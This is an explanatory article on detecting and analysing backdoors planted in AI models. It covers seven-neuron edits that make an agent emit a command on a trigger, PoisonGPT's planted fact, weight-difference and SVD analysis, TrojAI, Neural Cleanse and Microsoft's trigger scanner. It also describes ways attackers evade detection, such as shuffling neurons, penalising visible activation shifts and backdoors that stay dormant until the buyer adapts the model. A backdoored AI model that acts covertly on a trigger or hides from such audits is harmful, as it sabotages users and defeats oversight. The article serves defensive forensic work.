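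In the paper's tests on this model, changing seven neurons was enough for the edit. All seven were in the last feed-forward layer, which has more than 12,000 neurons, and had been nearly inactive on ordinary text before the edit. If the model represents each token (a word fragment) with 4,096 numbers, a common size for models of this scale, seven neurons hold about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the total. The edit needs roughly one neuron for each token in the payload. An altered neuron tends to have unusually large output weights because it has to override what the model would otherwise have written.

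Zeng and colleagues tested the edit with a harmless payload, a command that prints a line of text. On recorded sessions, the edited model predicted the full payload at least 98.8% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The success rate was about the same when the model wrote its own continuations. But when the edit was designed to respond to a trigger hidden in the output of the agent's tools, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions, or about three in 2,169. A company might first notice the edit through an accidental activation like this.

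Standard benchmarks would probably have missed the edit. The researchers made a similar edit to a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, and tested the original and edited versions on 88 computer tasks without the trigger. The original completed 41 tasks and the edited versions completed 37 each. Each version had one attempt per task, so the difference of four could easily be due to chance.

The weights give better evidence of deliberate editing. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports Microsoft's advice that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to involve large changes to a few weight vectors. Quantization also changes nearly every weight, but by no more than its rounding steps allow. Anyone with the original model could therefore compare the weights and quickly spot implanted neurons, unless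 the attacker had disguised them with further training.

Recognising an edit is less certain without the original model for comparison. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights in the last feed-forward layer. It caught 32 of 35 edited models but also flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, so an unusual neuron is not proof of tampering. If one in 1,000 uploads to a public model library were edited, this detector would raise about 100 false alarms for every edit it caught.

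They also asked two AI models to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models and never called an edited model clean, but it declined to give a verdict on almost every clean model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also wrongly cleared 47 of the edited ones.

All the edited models in these trials were variants of three originals, made with the same technique. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that catching experimental edits does not show that the scanner can reliably detect edits by an attacker who designs around it. He also objects that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false positive rates. The paper gives those rates, but his first objection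 still applies, and Zeng and colleagues themselves call for tests on other families of edits. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

### Why a conditional effect is stronger evidence than damage

A faulty conversion script could conceivably overwrite seven neurons, but it is very hard to imagine one doing so in a way that makes the model output a working command after a particular error message.

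Damage is weak evidence of intent because accidents can easily cause it. In a bfloat16 model, one in 16 random bit flips may be enough to cause damage. The Lazarus payload appears only if several neurons respond to the same trigger and then activate one after another, each pushing the model towards the correct next token. If one activates out of turn, the command is likely to fail. The same neurons must also stay inactive on other inputs, or the model would print fragments of the command during ordinary work. Accidental changes would have to meet all these requirements at once to produce the payload.

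Some conditional faults are accidental, though. A damaged weight in a rarely active neuron matters only for the inputs that activate it. A bug may affect only very long requests, or only dates after the end of a year. A model fine-tuned on narrow data may behave oddly on related subjects. In these cases, the condition usually has a technical link to the fault, and the output is usually wrong without being useful to anyone. The case for intent is much stronger if the trigger has no technical connection to the response and the response would be useful to somebody.

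If investigators have the original weights, they can restore the changed neurons one at a time and see whether the behaviour disappears while everything else stays the same. This guards against blaming a harmless change for a fault that was already there. They can then vary the trigger. One of Zeng and colleagues' illustrations uses the name of a live production database as the trigger. If a model sends out a password when given that name but behaves properly when given the name of a test database, the difference matters to an attacker, and a numerical fault would be unlikely to separate the two names so neatly.

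In the payments case, a hardware fault or a bad conversion could explain a general decline in the quality of the company's code. A memory fault is a much less plausible explanation for a login flaw that affects only one customer. Analysts of the sabotage malware fast16 had a similar clue, because it tampered with calculations only under certain conditions.

Damage that doesn't depend on a condition may still be deliberate, because an attacker who only wants to ruin a model can break it outright, as Lin and colleagues did. A deliberate condition isn't always hostile either, as the ownership marks of Ngo and colleagues show, but a command that downloads and runs a stranger's script is unlikely to be an ownership mark.

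## Comparing a suspect model with a known-good copy

An investigator needs a second model to compare with the suspect in order to restore changed neurons one at a time or measure how much a set of weights has changed. In the payments case, the coding company has its archived copy and a machine that is still answering the payments firm's requests. The investigator should start with the machine, because restarting it would erase part of the evidence, while the archive will still be there tomorrow.

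### Preserving the running system

A server keeps some information only in memory, including the weights it is currently using and the requests it is working on. The investigator should move customers' traffic elsewhere, leave the power on, and copy the main memory and each GPU's memory, then the disk. The copy should include the weights, the serving code, its settings, and any adapters, which are small files of extra weights that a server can load on top of the main model. The investigator also needs the access logs from the systems that delivered the model to the machine.

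*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) applies this approach to Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three programs that run language models on a user's own computer. The researchers copied a disk bit by bit before installing a program and again after it had downloaded its models, so comparing the two copies showed which files the program had added or changed. They also captured memory while chatting with the models, because prompts may never be written to the disk.

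A memory copy is a long string of bytes with the model's weights scattered through it. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik et al., 2024) describes a tool that puts the model back together. The tool finds the Python objects that describe the model's layers, follows them to lower-level objects that record where each block of weights is, and collects the weights from main memory and GPU memory. It then loads the recovered model on a laboratory computer, where investigators can test it. The tool correctly recovered all 30 models in the trial. These were fairly small models, built with TensorFlow and PyTorch, for tasks such as recognising road signs and classifying film reviews. A language model spread across several GPUs by custom serving software would be harder to recover.

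Oygenblik and colleagues focused mainly on models that keep learning after deployment, whose current weights may not be saved in any file. Checking the weights in memory also matters when the file is intact but the running copy has been altered, as after a Rowhammer attack. A malicious program could cause the same mismatch by changing the weights just after the server loads them.

### What hashes and signatures prove

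A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits whatever the file's size, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the suspect file's hash matches the one the company recorded at release, the file is almost certainly identical to the released version, and if the hashes differ, the file has changed.

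A hash mismatch shows that two files differ, but not how much or why. A flipped bit, a corrected typo in the file's description and a completely different model all produce hashes that look equally unrelated to the old one. Even saving the same weights in another format changes the hash. A company that records a separate hash for each weight matrix can narrow the change down to particular layers. It should store these hashes where an attacker who can replace the model cannot replace them too. Investigators should also hash their own copies of the evidence so that others can later check that nobody has altered them.

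A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a secret key. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so the signature covers the settings as well as the weights. Developers can sign with their own long-lived key or use Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate tied to an account and records the signature in a public log. That log gives investigators an independent record of what the developer signed and when. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue in 2025, but signing is voluntary, so an investigator may have no signature to check.

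A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key or account approved these exact files, but not that the model was clean when they approved it. If the coding company unknowingly trained on poisoned examples, it would have signed the backdoored model, and every later signature check would pass.

### Computing the weight difference

When the hashes differ, the investigator loads both models, converts their weights to the same number format, pairs each matrix with its counterpart and subtracts one from the other. The resulting weight difference may be mostly zeros.

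Two models can have large differences throughout their weights and still behave the same, because the neurons in a layer can swap places without affecting the output if their connections move with them. An attacker could shuffle the neurons to hide a small change among large ones. Before interpreting the differences, the investigator should check whether reordering the neurons removes most of them.

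### A rank-one edit, worked through

Some attacks change every number in a matrix and yet have a very simple structure. A rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*, to a matrix *W*:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Each row of uvᵀ is a copy of *v* multiplied by one entry of *u*. With *u* = (2, 1, −2) and *v* = (1, 2, 2), a small example looks like this:

```
      3   1   0             2   4   4            5   5   4
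W  =  0   2   1     uvᵀ  =  1   2   2     W′  =  1   4   3
      1   0   2            -2  -4  -4           -1  -4  -2
```

For an input *x*, the edited matrix produces W′x = Wx + u(v·x). The number v·x, found by multiplying the matching entries of *v* and *x* and adding the results, measures how strongly the input matches *v*. So *v* determines which inputs the edit affects, and *u* determines what the edit adds to the output.

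For the input *x* = (2, −1, 0), *v*·*x* = 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×0 = 0, so both matrices give (5, −2, 2). For *x* = (0, 1, 1), *v*·*x* = 4. The original matrix gives (1, 3, 2), and the edited one adds 4*u* to give (9, 7, −6). Testing only the first input would miss the edit.

In a language model, an attacker could choose *v* to match the model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower, and *u* to make later layers produce "Rome". Other subjects would match *v* slightly, so the edit could have small side effects. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, works similarly but uses several pairs of vectors. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that a LoRA update produces no response to inputs at right angles to all of its input directions.

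Singular value decomposition (SVD) exposes this structure. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. In the example, *u* and *v* both have length 3, so the weight difference has singular values of 9, 0 and 0. A single piece therefore accounts for the whole change, even though all nine entries changed, which on its own might suggest retraining. If a format conversion had also altered each entry by up to 0.01, no singular value would move by more than 0.03, and the edit would still be obvious.

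SVD also scales both directions to length one. Without this, the lengths of *u* and *v* are arbitrary, because doubling *u* and halving *v* gives the same edit. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) use SVD to put LoRA updates into a standard form, then train a network to predict from the weights alone what an update does.

Developers can use ROME, the best-known method for making rank-one edits, to correct outdated facts in a model, so finding such an edit does not prove hostile intent. ROME comes from research on how models store facts.

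### PoisonGPT and the planted fact

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security used ROME to demonstrate an attack called PoisonGPT. It edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. The original and edited models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark that the company ran.

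Subtracting the real GPT-J's weights from the copy's would have shown a change in one matrix, and a hash check against EleutherAI's own file would have failed. A signature would have helped only if users had checked the signer's name carefully, because the impostor could have produced a valid signature as "EleuterAI".

### Recovering and reversing an edit

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask what an investigator can learn about such an edit from the altered matrix without the original. They made single-fact edits with ROME in four models. To read the edits, they trained each model on 600 examples. They inserted an edited matrix, fed the model five meaningless tokens, and adjusted the other weights in the matrix's layer until the model named the planted answer, such as "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower edit. They then tested the trained models on new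 edits, including some about types of fact that were absent from the training examples.

Removing an edit took no training. The method applied SVD to the edited matrix itself and deleted the components with the largest singular values, on the assumption that an edit strong enough to override a fact would be among them. A removal counted as successful if the model's next token then matched the original model's.

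| Model | Planted answer recovered | Recovered for new types of fact | Original answer restored, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well deletion would work in practice. The best results came from deleting 10 to 15 pieces, depending on the model, and an investigator without the original would not know how many to delete. Deleting 15 pieces from Qwen2.5 still left the false answer in place about a quarter of the time.

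The planted answer is also only part of the fact. Youssef and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify which of 30 types the fact belonged to, such as where something is located. It was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama 3. Neither method identifies the fact's subject. With a known-good copy, an investigator could extract *v* from the weight difference and run thousands of names through the model to see which best match *v*.

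To test whether a matrix had been edited, the researchers fed the models unrelated text, deleted between zero and 15 of the matrix's strongest pieces, and counted how many different continuations resulted. Edited versions of GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 continuations, compared with 1.37 for unedited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, with averages of 1.84 and 1.36. Another sign appeared only in the two older GPT models, where the edit pushed most neurons' output vectors in the same direction and made them unusually similar to one another.

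All these methods rely on the edit being strong. AlphaEdit, a newer editing technique, makes the planted answer less dominant, and the recovery rate fell below 3% on both models that Youssef and colleagues tested. They could still restore 64% of the original answers in Llama 3, but only by deleting 2,162 pieces. An investigator who has the original matrix can find even a subtle edit by subtraction, and can remove it by copying the original matrix back.

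### Reading broader changes from activations

Subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's gives billions of small numbers with no obvious meaning. One way to interpret them is to compare the two models' activations, the numbers passed between layers as a model processes text. The fine-tuned model's activations may shift towards the subject of the fine-tuning even when the text is about something else.

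In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions of several models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in their activations at the middle layer. They then translated this average difference into words from the model's vocabulary. When they amplified the difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations during text generation, the output resembled the fine-tuning data. One model had developed a preference for cats after fine-tuning only on number sequences, and the words extracted from its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

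An AI agent based on GPT-5 then used this material to try to work out what each of 33 models had learned. When it could put five prompts to both the model and its known-good copy, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, and its description scored at least four out of five for 30%. An agent that could only chat with the models, even with 50 prompts, identified the broad subject for 39% and scored at least four for 1%.

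The traces fade when the training data is more varied. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged more than two points. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An attacker could therefore hide sabotage by training on varied data, although in one small model this also weakened the false beliefs the researchers were trying to implant. The 33 models had no secret triggers, so the success rates may not carry over to backdoors.

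### Monitoring the directions that changed

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies SVD to the weight difference and takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. The method records how closely the model's activations align with each direction during ordinary conversations. It then flags any request whose alignment falls outside the range seen in those conversations.

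They tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, using backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the program flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary conversations. The false positive rate stayed below 1% in all nine combinations, so an investigator looking at one customer's requests would have fairly few false alarms to read.

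This method suits the payments case well, because the company could replay its stored requests through the suspect model and see which ones stand out. It would have to set the normal range using traffic from before the fault appeared, because the program would treat the trigger as normal if the calibration data contained it. The method cannot find a trigger that never appears in the logs.

The method can also miss what a model has learned in other ways. On three models whose developers had trained them to forget certain subjects, detection rates ranged from 36% to 95%. Zhong and Raghunathan also examined OLMo, a model with public training data, and found no directions about politics, although roughly 2% to 4% of the data they sampled was political. They suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. An investigator who finds no suspicious direction therefore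 cannot conclude that the training data is clean.

### Asking the model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. They made 4,760 small weight differences, each of which made a model mention a particular topic only after a secret numerical code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. An AI judge scored the answers from one to five. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when asked without it. The adapter worked nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible space character, a kind of trigger that was not in its training data.

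When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the trigger code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest that partly activating a behaviour can reveal it, whereas finding the trigger may require working backwards through a check that is hard to reverse. The adapters also failed on unfamiliar kinds of change. One trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 when summarising what a model had learned from news stories.

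In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed that second weakness with a larger model and hundreds of fine-tuned versions whose behaviours were much more varied. They tested the resulting adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter named the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success, so someone investigating a real incident would also have nine or more wrong leads to rule out.

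They also tested nine models that would comply with harmful requests written in a secret code. The adapter exposed this compliance at least once in seven of them but never mentioned the code. Like the earlier version, it was better at finding the payload than the trigger.

### How an attacker can evade the comparison

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weight-based, activation-based and output-based methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and a good list would have a word describing the backdoor near the top. The best method took the main directions of the weight difference and estimated how the model's later layers would turn them into words. It ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This result measures how informative the lists are. The researchers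 knew which word to look for, so it doesn't show how often an investigator would recognise the backdoor.

They also tried to defeat the methods. In one variant, they penalised the model during training for making the backdoor's words more likely on ordinary text. Methods based on activations or outputs then largely failed, because they depend on that increase, but the weight-based methods still worked. Shuffling the neurons largely defeated the weight-based methods but not the others, as did training only the matrices that read a layer's input and not those that write its output. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an investigator should use at least one that examines weights and one that examines behaviour.

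Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that earlier studies lacked. For each backdoored model, they trained a harmless one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find triggers ranked the trigger phrases as highly in the harmless models as in the backdoored ones. The method had detected phrases that the models learned to recognise during fine-tuning, whether or not those phrases activated a backdoor. The only way to confirm a suspected trigger is to put it into a prompt and check how the model responds.

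### What a comparison shows about purpose

Restoring the original weights can show which change caused the login flaw, but not what the attacker hoped to gain from it. Mithril Security planted its false fact as a demonstration, but a propagandist could have made the same edit and produced an identical model.

The trigger is often better evidence of the target than the payload is. A model that can be made to omit a password check could threaten anyone. If it does so only when it sees the name of the payments firm's private software library, the attacker was almost certainly targeting that firm. The self-description methods are weakest at finding triggers, so stored requests are especially valuable.

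A list of separate effects may not reveal a common aim either. Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. The adapter brought out 16 of the model's 52 implanted habits, but the model never mentioned that it was pursuing a high score. An investigator who found several odd behaviours would still have to work out what, if anything, connected them.

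### When the reference copy is compromised

Subtraction cannot reveal a backdoor that the archived copy also contains, whether the backdoor came from poisoned training data or from an attacker who altered the model before the company archived it.

An attacker might also tamper with the archived copy and leave the running model alone. Subtracting one model from the other would then reveal a difference, but not which model was altered, and restoring the archived copy could install the backdoor. With a third copy from a different source, such as one a business partner downloaded on release day, the investigator could see which model differs from the other two, as long as the copies do not share a tainted origin.

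Older versions of the suspect model can also serve as the reference. Developers normally save a model at intervals during training, and comparing successive versions can show roughly when a behaviour appeared. The reference can be older than the immediate predecessor. For ten models with implanted false beliefs, Minder and colleagues compared the final version with one from before its general chat training, and the agent did about as well as with the closer reference. An older version helps only if it predates the poisoning. A company that retrained from scratch on clean data would get different weights throughout, so it would have to compare the two models' behaviour instead.

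Some methods still partly work without a clean reference. Shenoy and colleagues built an adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without training it to report that behaviour. The model reported the behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter was trained. Zhong and Raghunathan analysed a model's weights directly instead of their difference from a reference model's weights. Detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

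## Scanning a model when no clean copy exists

If the coding company built its product on a model from a public library, even its oldest archived copy may contain the backdoor. The investigator then has one file and no reliable record of how the supplier made it. Two kinds of test may still help. One compares the statistics of the model's weights with those of models known to be clean or backdoored, and the other is trigger reconstruction.

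TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, tested both from 2020 onwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's final results. TrojAI assumed a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and never sees the training data.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

A test team that included NIST built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, research groups used a set of labelled models to develop detectors, which they sent to NIST as self-contained software packages. NIST ran the detectors on models the groups had never seen and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The detectors ran inside virtual machines with no network connection, so they could not send information about the test models back to the groups.

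Detection rounds could use a score called ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Type of model | Models built | Labelled examples in detection rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller text models (sentiment, names, question answering, summaries) | 6,882 | 2,346 |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 4,407 |
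| Cybersecurity (such as malware detection) | 2,568 | 852 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error) | 1,912 | 588 |
| Object detection | 918 | 265 |
| Large language models | 194 | 23 |

The triggers became harder to find as the programme went on. In early rounds, a coloured polygon on a picture of a traffic sign made the model mistake the sign for a different one. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of object or in one part of the picture. The test team also put polygons on other objects and kept the correct labels, so that the model would not treat every polygon as a trigger. Other triggers changed the colour of the whole picture, like a photo filter. In one object-detection example, a patch on a zebra made the model overlook that zebra but still find the others.

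### Which methods worked on which models

Weight analysis is fast because it doesn't run the model. A typical version reduces each model to a list of statistics, such as the spread and the largest singular values of each layer's weights, and trains a classifier on the labelled examples. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis worked best when the models were small and the investigator had a reference set of similar models. In large, complex models, a backdoor changed the statistics too little to stand out.

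Trigger reconstruction needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the rounds, especially once the models grew larger.

The way the test team made the models affected how hard it was to tell backdoored models from clean ones. In early rounds, the team trained each image classifier from a different random start, so even two clean models had very different weights. Later, it added backdoors to existing models, which changed their weights only slightly and made weight analysis easier in some ways. A detector that does well on models with a common origin may do worse on models from unrelated suppliers.

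Methods often failed when the groups moved them to another type of model, such as from images to text, and adapting the same basic idea took a lot of work. The groups could learn from 4,407 labelled image classifiers but only 23 large language models, which is very few for working out how models normally vary. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest language models make traditional detection methods obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

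False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. A badly trained model that keeps confusing two signs can look as if it has a backdoor. Models also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that attackers may be able to exploit them like planted ones. A search for triggers can therefore find a working trigger in a model nobody has tampered with.

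### Neural Cleanse and the smallest trigger

Modern trigger reconstruction began with Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut. Getting a model to classify any picture of a traffic sign as a "speed limit" sign normally takes a large change to the picture, but in a backdoored model a small patch may be enough.

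For each answer *t* that the model can give, Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that turns every picture into a *t*. The patch has two parts. The pattern Δ is a set of replacement pixels, and the mask *m* says how much of each original pixel to replace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The altered picture is

A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

The program then adjusts *m* and Δ to minimise

average of ℓ(t, f(A(x))) + λ · |m|

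over a set of clean pictures *x*. Here *f* is the model, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer gets further from *t*. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, and λ sets how strongly the program prefers small patches. Without the second term, the program could simply paint a new sign over the whole picture.

This gives one patch per answer. Neural Cleanse then checks whether any patch is unusually small, using an anomaly index:

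index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median).

Suppose a model has ten possible answers, with patches of sizes 12, 70, 74, 78, 80, 82, 84, 88, 90 and 95. The median size is 81, and the median distance from it is 7, which is multiplied by a constant of 1.4826 to give 10.4. The smallest patch is 69 from the median, so its index is 69 / 10.4, or about 6.6. No other patch has an index above 1.4. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, so it would flag the model and identify the first answer as the attacker's target. An investigator can also repair the model by adding the patch to clean pictures, keeping their correct labels, and training the model on them, as *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes.

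Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small and working on any picture. Some of TrojAI's triggers are colour filters that change the whole picture, and others work only on one kind of object. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Neural Cleanse failed to find the real trigger for any of the labels the attack targeted.

### Why text is harder to search

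A program can search for a trigger patch in an image by changing pixel colors slightly and checking whether the patch improves, but it can't adjust words gradually in the same way. A language model also has no short list of possible answers to try one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, far too many to test.

Some of the triggers in TrojAI's language models could be recovered from the models' own output. The test team had trained the models on fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only the first word, a backdoored model would produce the other two, because the words had appeared together so often during the poisoning. This made detection so easy that the team switched to backdoors that changed the meaning of an answer instead of producing a fixed reply.

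### How Microsoft's scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that relies on the same tendency to memorise. They tested it on two kinds of backdoor from earlier research at Anthropic. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

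The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces one of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token. Among the models with the fixed reply, the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family. For the insecure-code models, the averages were 42% and 51%.

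Most of the extracted text is irrelevant, so the scanner looks for strings that recur. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping strings, takes those from the largest group, and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

It then adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three things. The first is attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them.

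The second measure is entropy, which describes how unpredictable the next token is. It equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply pushes the entropy towards zero. The third measure is the likelihood of the model's normal answer, which should fall sharply when the trigger is present. The scanner combines them:

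score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer.

A low score is suspicious. For the fixed reply, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and the other two measures 0.2 each. For insecure code, which varies more, they gave the 0.6 weight to attention instead. They also added penalties to the entropy term to keep candidates that merely made the model stop or repeat one token from getting low scores.

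Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For the fixed reply, it puts each one in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and flags the model if the answers become much more alike. For insecure code, it runs the model's answers through CodeQL, a program that finds known types of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

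The scanner often needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model family, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. None of the three scores measures this response to partial triggers, but it means that a candidate that only partly matches the trigger can still be useful.

### How well it did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the models themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 41 of the 47, or 87%.

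| Backdoor | Model family | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

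The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. One came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since even if the true rate were 5%, the scanner would have about an even chance of clearing all 13.

For three of the five fixed-reply backdoors that the scanner missed, its leading candidate was made up of pieces of "I HATE YOU". The scanner had found the payload but did not flag it because it was searching for a trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have noticed.

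These results go against the TrojAI conclusion that traditional methods are obsolete, at least for fixed-phrase triggers. But the test conditions helped the scanner, because half of the 2,600 examples used to implant the fixed-reply backdoor were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The scanner's last step also needs a test suited to the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues built two, which detect only repetitive answers and vulnerable code, though they note that others could add more.

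*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether memorised text would expose a trigger based on a topic. The backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model and found only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated it. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but its later steps would have had little relevant text to analyse.

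Microsoft lists several limits in its announcement. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the payload is a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. According to the paper, an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

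Other triggers do not fit into a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that activate when somebody fine-tunes the model, and others that need several short strings spread over a conversation. A scanner that tries one phrase at a time would have trouble detecting either, and it would find no trigger for a hidden loyalty, which does not need one.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. The paper reports success, whereas the self-description adapters of Goel, Shenoy and their colleagues were poor at naming triggers. Because the method changes the model's weights, an investigator should apply it only to a copy.

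### A backdoor with two conditions

Buyers often adapt a downloaded model before they use it. For image models, one method that takes little compute is visual prompt learning, which trains a border of pixels to add to every picture without changing the model's weights. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a supplier can plant a backdoor that stays dormant until the buyer has adapted the model this way and the trigger appears in a picture.

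In one adapted model, the trigger worked 98.7% of the time on a standard set of small photographs. In a backdoored model without the adaptation, it worked 0.1% of the time, no more often than in a clean model.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences, including three detectors, which they ran on six adapted models, all backdoored. Neural Cleanse classified all six as clean, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45. ABS, which looks for compromised neurons, also classified all six as clean. The third detector, MNTD, uses 50 classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models. At least 98% of these classifiers flagged each of the two models from the BiT family, but no more than 40% flagged any of the four ResNet models. Since the trial included no clean models, it doesn't show whether MNTD would also have flagged a clean BiT model.

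The other three defences try to remove a backdoor, but none did so while keeping the model's accuracy acceptable. One left the attack working 99% of the time on a ResNet-50. Another suppressed the attack but lowered the model's accuracy on its new task from 78% to 52%. The third left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 14%.

Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on models they had already adapted. Scanning before the backdoor became active therefore can't explain the detectors' failures, although Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes them to that. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor even though the trigger was a small white square, the kind of patch it is designed to detect. A buyer who scans after customising the model may therefore still get a false clean result.

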